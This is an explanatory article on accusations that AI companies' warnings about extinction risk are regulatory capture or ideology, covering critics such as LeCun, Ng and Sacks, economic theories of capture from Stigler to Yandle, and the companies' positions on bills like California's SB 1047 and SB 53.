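# Do warnings about AI risk serve corporate interests? The regulatory capture charge and the TESCREAL critique

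## The accusations and who makes them

Existential-risk advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently and severely damage humanity's prospects, and to get them to act to prevent it. Its best-known document is a short statement from May 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. Business Insider highlighted three signatories, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who were all running companies that build AI.

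AI companies have warned that their products might cause human extinction. Companies do not usually say this about what they sell, and many critics have concluded that the warnings must serve some other purpose, though they disagree about which.

Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of these three labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the "four biggest AI labs", all endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, 2026. In this dispute, these firms are the incumbents, the established companies with the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, which customers use over the internet without holding a copy. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose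 developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Meta, which owns Facebook, championed open weights for years, and Nvidia, which sells AI chips, also champions them.

Effective altruism and longtermism come up constantly in this debate. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and its donors are major funders of AI safety work. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. On this view, if the future could hold far more people than the present, even a small cut in the chance of extinction from AI matters a great deal. But a person can fear extinction from AI without being an effective altruist or a longtermist, since it would also kill everyone now alive.

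Regulatory capture occurs when officials make or apply regulation to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, to the public's detriment. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece from the right, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier. This is entry-barrier capture, in which rules burden newcomers more than incumbents. An industry can also weaken, delay or prevent rules it dislikes, which scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call corrosive capture. People who accuse AI companies of capture nearly always mean entry-barrier capture.

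### Five accusations

Critics make at least five separate accusations, often several at a time. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made two of them, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He complained that AI executives were frightening governments into rules that suited their companies, and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harms such as the exploitation of workers. The two complaints need different evidence because either could be true without the other. A licensing law, for example, could shut out competitors without drawing attention away from other harms.

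LeCun is the leading proponent of the charge that warnings about AI risk help create barriers to rivals. An audit or a license may cost a small firm about as much as a large one, so a company with billions in revenue can afford it, while a startup may not survive the expense. Open-weight developers have a further problem, because they cannot monitor or recall a model once they have published it. A law that made developers responsible for every later use could leave closed models as the only practical kind. LeCun's employer, Meta, had a stake in this. It gave away its Llama models, and The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that the company might hope to turn them into a kind of operating system for AI applications and earn money from services on top. The article also said that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, could choose his employers and was probably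 speaking his own mind.

Many people accuse AI companies of using warnings to advertise their products, though no one obviously leads them. They argue that a company that calls its model dangerous also tells buyers and investors that the model is powerful. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described the American left as having to get over its suspicion that AI risk was a marketing tactic. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, a firm that sells market data to investors, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the companies listed their shares. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Rolfes argued that a reputation as the safest bet would also help the largest labs block smaller competitors. He called this advantage a "moat", a word critics of regulation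 also use, but the moat he described would not depend on legislation.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a security research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the same Associated Press story that talk of existential risk distracts from dangers that exist today. She pointed to AI systems that armed forces already use to kill people. Her claim is about priorities, so it could be right even if extinction is possible, but it depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

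David Sacks is the most prominent person to allege that self-interested donors manufacture the alarm about AI. He is a San Francisco venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, so he has a hand in the policy that the warnings threaten. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. The Townhall writer pointed to Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two investors in Anthropic who also give money to AI safety groups. Their investments and donations are on record, but the claim that they give in order to raise the value of their shares is an inference about motive, and the opinion piece offers little evidence for it beyond the overlap.

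The last accusation is that the warnings express an ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to eugenics and criticize it from the left. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece for the conservative outlet The Blaze, criticized effective altruism from the right, calling it a "bizarre, left-wing ideology" in which Anthropic had wrapped its commercial ambitions. These two descriptions of the movement's politics are hard to reconcile.

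The ideology charge also fits badly with the advertising charge, at least when a critic makes both against the same person, because someone who invents a danger to sell a product lacks an ideologue's belief in the doctrine.

### The record since 2023

The investor Bill Gurley talked of capture before LeCun did. In September 2023, four months after Altman asked the Senate for regulation, Gurley told an audience that incumbents were spreading "a negative open-source message" to officials because open models were their biggest threat (Fortune, 2023).

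Andrew Ng applied the charge to warnings of extinction at the end of that October. Ng co-founded Google Brain, a research team that Google later merged into DeepMind, and had taught Altman at Stanford. He told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He objected most to licensing, which he expected to crush innovation. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) listed his business interests, including the education companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, and carried two replies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a big-tech conspiracy. Musk said the danger lay in supercomputer clusters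 costing billions, "not some startup in a garage".

On October 29, 2023, just before Ng's interview appeared, LeCun made the charge in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. He was therefore accusing the executives of self-interest, but his fellow academics only of bad judgment.

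In December, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group that favors open development. IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, called the warnings about open models "a classic regulatory capture approach" and likened them to Microsoft's old resistance to open-source software that could compete with Windows. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, from the other side of the dispute. That spring he had acknowledged a financial motive, saying there were obviously "near-term and commercial incentives against open source", and added that a sufficiently powerful system would also be too dangerous to publish.

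Two years later the charge had reached the White House. On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". His preamble to the essay in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025) describes AI systems as complex in ways that their makers can't fully explain or predict, which he calls "inherently very scary". Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

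Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* summarized his reply that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, preferred a single federal standard, and had backed a California transparency law only because Washington had not acted. He also said that simple rules with size thresholds would protect startups. This directly addresses the entry-barrier charge, since a rule that exempts small firms cannot burden them in the way Sacks described. The exemption offers less protection to a small firm that hopes to grow past the threshold.

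The following month Anthropic reported a cyberattack that, by its account, AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied that companies such as Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules against open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). By then he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta, so loyalty to his employer is a weaker explanation for this post than it might be for his 2023 post.

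Sacks made his longest statement on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published an essay asking the industry and the government to "pace the frontier". Townhall (2026) printed the full text. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," Sacks wrote. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most advanced models, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law, or evaluators such as METR, a testing nonprofit whose independence from Anthropic he disputed. He also gave commercial reasons for their caution, saying that a serious cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims and that customers prefer models that behave predictably. He said the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down on their own. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or else an election-season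 "psyop".

Sacks had at least proposed a test, but passing it could raise antitrust problems. He told two competitors to agree not to build superintelligence and, in the same post, to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law. The Townhall writer, who shares his suspicion of Anthropic, thought a conversation between rivals about how fast each would move was a real problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The companies have since done part of what Sacks asked. On November 30, 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and in the same essay he again asked Congress for binding rules, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Sacks again replied "regulatory capture", this time spelling out the fixed-cost argument, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us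 plainly*.

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, in posts that ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quoted. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump expects the proposed rules to ruin Anthropic, whereas Sacks expects them to enrich it, though some readers took the posts as a louder version of Sacks's argument. Vice President JD Vance sounded more puzzled, and told reporters it was a "bit weird" for companies to beg the government to regulate them, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026).

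### One charge, many policies

The people who make these accusations want very different policies. Sacks prefers product liability and market discipline to an approval process. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In 2023, LeCun accepted regulation of AI products but opposed regulation of research and development. Ng said he favored "thoughtful regulation". Shoker wants attention to military use and other present dangers, which would presumably mean more government action in those areas. Gebru and Torres object to any attempt to build a general-purpose superhuman system.

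Companies also don't divide neatly into open-weight and closed camps. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organized a letter in support of open models in July 2026, OpenAI signed it along with Meta, Microsoft and Google, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Some of the sharpest accusers believe in the danger themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk in September 2026 was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up for real restrictions. Like Shoker, he thinks the executives' warnings are a distraction, but from stopping the executives rather than from present harms.

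The accusers have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the build-out slowed. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, a hostile article in a left-leaning magazine, cited disclosures showing that Trump had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies. If a stake in the outcome were enough to dismiss Amodei's warnings, it would also be enough to dismiss Huang's and Trump's reassurances, and the views of anyone else with money in the industry.

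### Sincerity, gain and truth

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether the speakers believe what they say, who would gain from the rules they propose, and whether the risk is real. Almost any combination of answers is possible, and people in the dispute already hold many of them.

Reed Albergotti, a technology editor who says he has years of practice in weighing corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who wants AI development to stop. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but accused the company of hypocrisy, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve while it builds the thing it fears. A reporter's impression of character is weak evidence of sincerity.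 Better evidence would be conduct that hurts the speaker's own interests, or warnings made before there was anything to sell.

AI companies can profit from regulation even if their warnings are sincere. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, allows that Amodei may have "some benevolent intentions" but argues that his proposals would still produce a cartel. The investor Marc Andreessen has applied to AI the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which describes a coalition of sincere moral advocates and firms that profit from the same rule. Finding out who gains requires checking which firms the proposed rules bind, what compliance would cost, and whether the companies that asked for the rules in public also supported them in private.

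Whether the warnings are true depends on the machines and the people who control them, and the lobbying record cannot settle it. LeCun seems to have understood this better than some who repeat his charge. He told his fellow scientists that they were helping lobbyists, but he called their doomsday scenarios "preposterous" on other grounds, arguing that engineers could build AI systems with objectives and guardrails that keep them under control. The strength of that argument does not depend on whether Altman ever spoke to a senator.

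## Economic theory of safety rules that protect established firms

Companies can profit from rules that they have to obey. Economists described several ways this can happen long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and their models are most useful for working out who would gain from a safety rule.

### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler claimed that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. People now treat the article as a founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

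Stigler argued that a cash subsidy is worth much less to an industry if newcomers can enter and claim a share of it, so he expected every industry with enough political power to seek regulation that controls entry. His example was the quota system that limited American oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He also expected industries to seek help against substitutes, as butter producers did against margarine. Open-weight AI models are a substitute for the closed models that some companies sell access to.

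The public loses more from such favors than the industry gains. Stigler argued that democracies grant them anyway because each voter loses too little to make it worth learning about the policy, while producers have a lot at stake and can offer a political party votes and money. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups can organize more easily.

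The political process also gives small firms more influence than they have in the market. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 percent. An AI law that exempts startups is therefore compatible with Stigler's theory, even if large firms asked for the law.

Stigler's best evidence came from trucks. By the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads, every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed less well over long distances) and where more of the highways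 had a good surface. Together these three factors accounted for half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The first two reflect private interests, but the third reflects the damage that heavy trucks do to poor roads, so a rule can apparently serve a rival's interest and deal with a real hazard at the same time.

Stigler was less successful at predicting when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. He admitted that the results were "not robust", and more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. These results support an anniversary essay in ProMarket that puts overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

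### How a rule can hurt rivals more

Stigler explained why firms would want to keep rivals out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed that a firm could also profit by making it more expensive for rivals to stay in the market. A firm that tries to ruin its competitors by cutting prices loses money while it waits for them to fail. If it can raise their costs instead, they produce less, and it can immediately raise its own price or take a larger share of the market. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. A law requiring every AI developer to run the safety tests that a leading laboratory already runs would have nearly the same effect.

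Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, who expand until the cost of producing one more unit equals the market price. When a rule raises that marginal cost, the small firms supply less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains, even if it sells no more than before, when the price goes up by more than its own average cost. In symbols, the rule is sure to pay if

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − s) × η]

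where ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is s. Customers' sensitivity to price is ε, and η is how readily the small firms expand when the price rises. Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is one half, ε is 1 and η is 2. The right-hand side is then 2, so the dominant firm profits if the rule raises its rivals' marginal cost by more than twice as much as its own average cost. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, ε is zero and any difference is enough.

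A dominant firm might therefore support a rule that costs it money. Anthropic or OpenAI could still have a commercial motive for proposing rules that it would have to follow itself. The public does not necessarily lose when rivals do. Salop and Scheffman allowed that consumers could be better off, even at a higher price, if a strategy that raised rivals' costs also raised demand. A safety standard might raise demand by giving customers a reason to trust the product.

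The model fits some AI rules badly, though. An audit costs about the same whether a thousand people use an AI model or a hundred million do, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* notes that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. With a fixed cost, an established firm gains mainly if some rivals leave the market or never enter it. If they all stay, the firm gains little in return for its own added expense.

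### A $10 million compliance bill

On a 2023 podcast, Marc Andreessen said big companies wanted a barrier that would require anyone in the AI business to have "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", Fortune reported. Some invented numbers illustrate how such a barrier would work and how an exemption would change it.

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. A firm with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.05 percent of its revenue, while a firm with $50 million would pay 20 percent. The smaller firm's share is 400 times as large, and the expense could easily exceed its profit.

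An exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue would spare the small firm, but a firm just above the threshold would still pay 2 percent of its revenue, 40 times the large firm's share. If a company just below the threshold keeps ten cents of each additional dollar as profit, it would have to add about $100 million in revenue before the extra profit covered the cost. It might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger company. Firms of this size may also be the ones an incumbent worries about most. But a cost of 2 percent is unlikely to stop a company whose sales are doubling every year.

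A company's revenue is a poor guide to whether it can afford to comply with safety rules, and an even worse guide to whether it is dangerous. A startup with no sales and $2 billion from investors could afford the lawyers it needs to comply, and could also train a powerful model. A legislator mainly worried about safety might therefore set the threshold by the computing power used in training, as some bills do.

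The example also assumes that every firm pays the same amount. If the charge rose with the number of users or computing power, the large firm would pay more, and most of the barrier would disappear.

### A ban on publishing weights

A restriction on releasing model weights works differently, because a developer cannot comply by spending more. If a law banned publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, a large company that gives its models away, as Meta did with Llama, would have to stop just as a startup would. Developers who already keep their weights private would not have to change what they do.

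The ban would also affect companies that don't publish models. A startup might run an open model on rented computers for $1 million a year, while a closed-model company would charge it $3 million for the same service. The ban would raise the startup's annual costs by $2 million and give the closed-model company a customer. These costs grow with each user the startup serves, so Salop and Scheffman's condition applies directly. The condition is also easy to meet because the dominant firm's own costs hardly change.

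Liability for misuse burdens open-weight developers more than an audit but less than a ban. They could buy insurance, but a small developer might find no insurer willing to cover every downloaded copy.

These rules would hurt open-weight developers because nobody can recall a published model. A person who feared the models might want the rules for the same reason.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised that many regulators already understood economics, and more surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He published his explanation in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists lobbied for laws that closed bars on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because the bars were their competition.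 Yandle thought such efforts succeeded most often when the public had a serious concern, like alcohol, and the "solution" could move money from one group to another. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the Baptists-and-bootleggers theory to AI, using Prohibition as his example instead of the Sunday laws. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity's existence ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved vendors from startups and open-source competitors. He argued that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right. As evidence, he said that big banks co-opted the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial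 crisis, and that the banks considered "too big to fail" in 2008 had since grown much larger.

The economist Sam Peltzman draws a milder lesson from the same law. He thinks regulations can do good on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Dodd-Frank aimed to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Large drug companies likewise find it easier than small ones to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective. Big banks would have grown whether they had co-opted the reform or merely survived it, so their growth does not favor Andreessen's account over Peltzman's.

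AI companies also fit the bootlegger role imperfectly, because they would have to comply with the rules, while a bootlegger ignores the law he supports and bears none of its costs. They are more like the industry representatives Yandle met in Washington, who preferred keeping a costly rule to losing the protection it gave them.

Andreessen weakens his own distinction by adding that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Hardly anyone who studies AI risk for a living could count as a Baptist by that test. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as examples and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits of AI as well as concerns. Jacobs also complained that Andreessen never examines his own motives. Andreessen's firm backs AI startups, and he wants "no regulatory barriers to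 open source whatsoever". Still, Andreessen says that attacking people's motives is not enough, and that both groups' arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

### When companies want weaker rules

If investors like Andreessen persuaded a government to drop a useful safety law, that would be capture too. Daniel Carpenter examined this form, known as corrosive capture, in a chapter on the FDA's regulation of drugs in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a Tobin Project book he edited with David Moss.

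A company has reason to oppose a rule when compliance would cost it more than it would gain from its rivals' difficulties. A $10 million audit would barely affect the firm with $20 billion in revenue in the earlier example, but a rule that delayed its next model and cost it 5 percent of a year's revenue would lose it $1 billion. The firm could profit by supporting the audit and fighting the delay, so evidence of one kind of capture does not rule out the other.

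Stigler had already described how the losers from a proposed rule can "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation" if they can organize. He found a hint of this in the licensing of veterinarians, which came later in states with more livestock, presumably because farmers did not want to pay more. An AI company could ask for a voluntary code instead of a law, or it could seek preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, and then resist strong federal rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects that the vast majority of efforts made in the name of AI safety have been voluntary and industry-led. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* also worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation.

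Lawmakers cannot use the same remedy for both kinds of capture. Exempting more firms from a rule lowers the barrier to entry, but a company that wants to escape the rule may have asked for that exemption.

### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage, and he described the harms and injustices that could result. Salop and Scheffman's work makes it hard to deny that incumbents could exploit such rules. But Metcalf's argument also implies that AI safety rules are more vulnerable than rules about drugs, banks or trucks, which needs further support.

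A handful of powerful companies build the most capable AI models, and by Olson's reasoning they should find it easy to organize. But their opponents, who include Nvidia and large venture investors, are also few and rich. Stigler found that businesses employed relatively few members of the licensed occupations, and reasoned that employers have an incentive to oppose licensing. Businesses buy a great deal of AI, so they would also have an incentive to oppose rules that raised its price.

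Incumbents could use public fear to justify rules that protect them. The R Street Institute, which also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25 percent said the same of its benefits. But people also fear unsafe drugs and bank failures, and a frightened public might demand rules that incumbents would oppose, such as a ban on their next models.

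Officials also depend on the industry for expertise. AI Now reports that companies such as Scale AI set, or helped to set, many safety validation standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. This gives companies influence over technical details that can affect which firms bear the costs of compliance. They could use that influence to make the standards lax as easily as to make them expensive to meet.

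The best reason to think AI is special may be that nobody can easily check whether a rule meant to prevent extinction works. A drug regulator, by contrast, can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. A useless extinction rule could protect incumbents for decades without anyone being able to prove it useless. A company could also make a useful rule ineffective, and the public might not find out until it was too late.

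Theory therefore gives more support to the claim that safety rules are vulnerable to capture than to the claim that they are "particularly vulnerable". The harm from capture also depends on what would happen without the rule. If the risk is real, a rule that reduces it and also shelters large firms could be better than no rule, as with Peltzman's drug approvals. If the risk is imaginary, the rule harms the public by sheltering those firms and brings no safety benefit. The danger of capture is therefore not a decisive argument against a law until someone has estimated the risk.

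### From gain to motive

Stigler encouraged economists to infer a regulation's original purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars have done this far too readily. One of their examples is a federal standard for cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they presumably valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could also have lasted because of inertia, the difficulty of changing any American policy, or broad public support.

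A document predicting that a rule will help an industry does not by itself prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission enforcing it could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one potentially interested observer predicted. An email in which an AI executive looked forward to a rival's compliance costs would be good evidence of that executive's motive, but it would not prove that lawmakers wrote the rule for the company's benefit. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, also requires that it happen "consistently or repeatedly", so one favorable clause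 in one law would not be enough.

A firm may stand to gain from a rule, but this does not prove that it acted for that reason. The inference is especially weak for AI safety, because a company that sincerely feared its own models would already employ safety staff and run tests. A law requiring those things would cost it little and its careless rivals a lot. It would gain as much as a cynical company that had hired the same staff to profit from the law.

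### What each explanation predicts

Behavior can distinguish explanations that theory alone cannot. A sincere advocate and a company trying to hinder its open-weight rivals might both support a ban on publishing weights, so that support is weak evidence of motive. If the company also backed rules that hurt its own business more than its rivals', that would be stronger evidence of sincerity. The predictions below are tendencies, since a sincere advocate may accept a threshold she dislikes to get a bill passed, and a company may pursue both kinds of capture at once.

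| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture | Sincere advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supports which rule** | Incumbents back licenses and audits that they can easily afford; startups and open-weight developers object | Companies and their investors oppose binding rules or offer voluntary ones instead | People with nothing to sell back strict rules; companies back them even when they would lose more than their rivals |
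| **Thresholds** | Incumbents want low thresholds, or at least ones that catch growing rivals | Companies want thresholds high or narrow enough to leave out their own models | Advocates want thresholds that follow the danger of the model, whatever the size of its developer |
| **Liability** | Incumbents want liability that they can insure against and that makes open-weight developers answer for later misuse | Companies want caps, immunity or exemptions for themselves | Advocates want liability that reaches the largest developers; sincere companies accept it for their own models |
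| **Open weights** | Closed-model companies want broad restrictions, even on models that add little danger | Companies that publish or depend on open models oppose any restriction | Advocates want restrictions only on models they consider dangerous, including those of companies they like |

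## What AI companies asked lawmakers for

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Of everything the leading AI companies have requested, the licensing proposal fits entry-barrier capture best, because a license keeps out anyone who cannot get one and OpenAI already had the best-known product. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects and that only models above some level of capability should need a license, but he did not say what that level should be. If Congress had set it high, the agency might have supervised only two or three companies, including OpenAI.

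In the European Union, however, OpenAI argued against a proposal by some lawmakers to treat general-purpose models as "high-risk" under the AI Act, which was then being written. The act puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff. In a paper that it sent to EU officials in 2022 and that Time magazine published in June 2023, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although some uses of it could be. The European Parliament's text that June left general-purpose models out of the high-risk class. A week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he took this back two days later.

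Altman's defenders can say that the two positions are consistent, since he wanted licenses for future models that might be dangerous and lighter rules for existing ones. But a company that wanted credit for accepting regulation and preferred it to start later would choose the same arrangement.

Congress never created the agency, and Altman stopped asking for it. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. By then OpenAI had more serious competitors than in 2023, so if it had wanted licensing to keep competitors out, it should have wanted it even more. A new administration hostile to such rules may better explain the change, although this would mean that OpenAI fits its requests to what Washington will accept.

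### Bills in the states

After 2023, the companies had to take positions on actual bills. Most of these bills set their thresholds partly by computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Proposal | Main content | Whom it would bind | Where it stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047 (2024)** | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
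| **Moratorium on state AI laws (2025)** | A ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI | The states | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 |
| **California SB 53 (2025)** | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
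| **New York RAISE Act (2025)** | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for incident reports | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| **Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 2026)** | Published safety plans, licensed auditors, a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI | Developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Its sponsors followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act |
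| **Anthropic's framework (June 2026) and draft bill (October 2026)** | Testing, outside evaluators, a power to halt dangerous models; the draft overrides some state laws | In the framework, developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Anthropic has promised to revise the draft |

Large companies could have supported SB 1047, a bill that would have bound almost no one else. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the risks it addressed were a federal matter and that it would drive engineers out of California. Google, Meta, Marc Andreessen's firm and many startup founders also opposed it. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made many of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom objected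 that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when a small specialized model could be just as dangerous.

OpenAI and Google took the same side as the startups they supposedly wanted to shut out, which does not fit a simple story of incumbents using regulation to keep out competitors. The bill's high threshold helps explain this, since it exempted startups and so offered large companies little protection from them.

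Anthropic's amendments look more like corrosive capture. The company asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models (the most advanced ones) and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should punish bad results and leave the methods to developers. That is a sensible way to regulate many products but an odd preference for a company that fears an irreversible disaster. Still, the amended bill was stronger than any American law then in force on catastrophic AI risk.

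Newsom signed SB 53, a less demanding bill, in September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European schemes. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and that other parties had limited the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Amodei's statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

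In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law before she signed it that December. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

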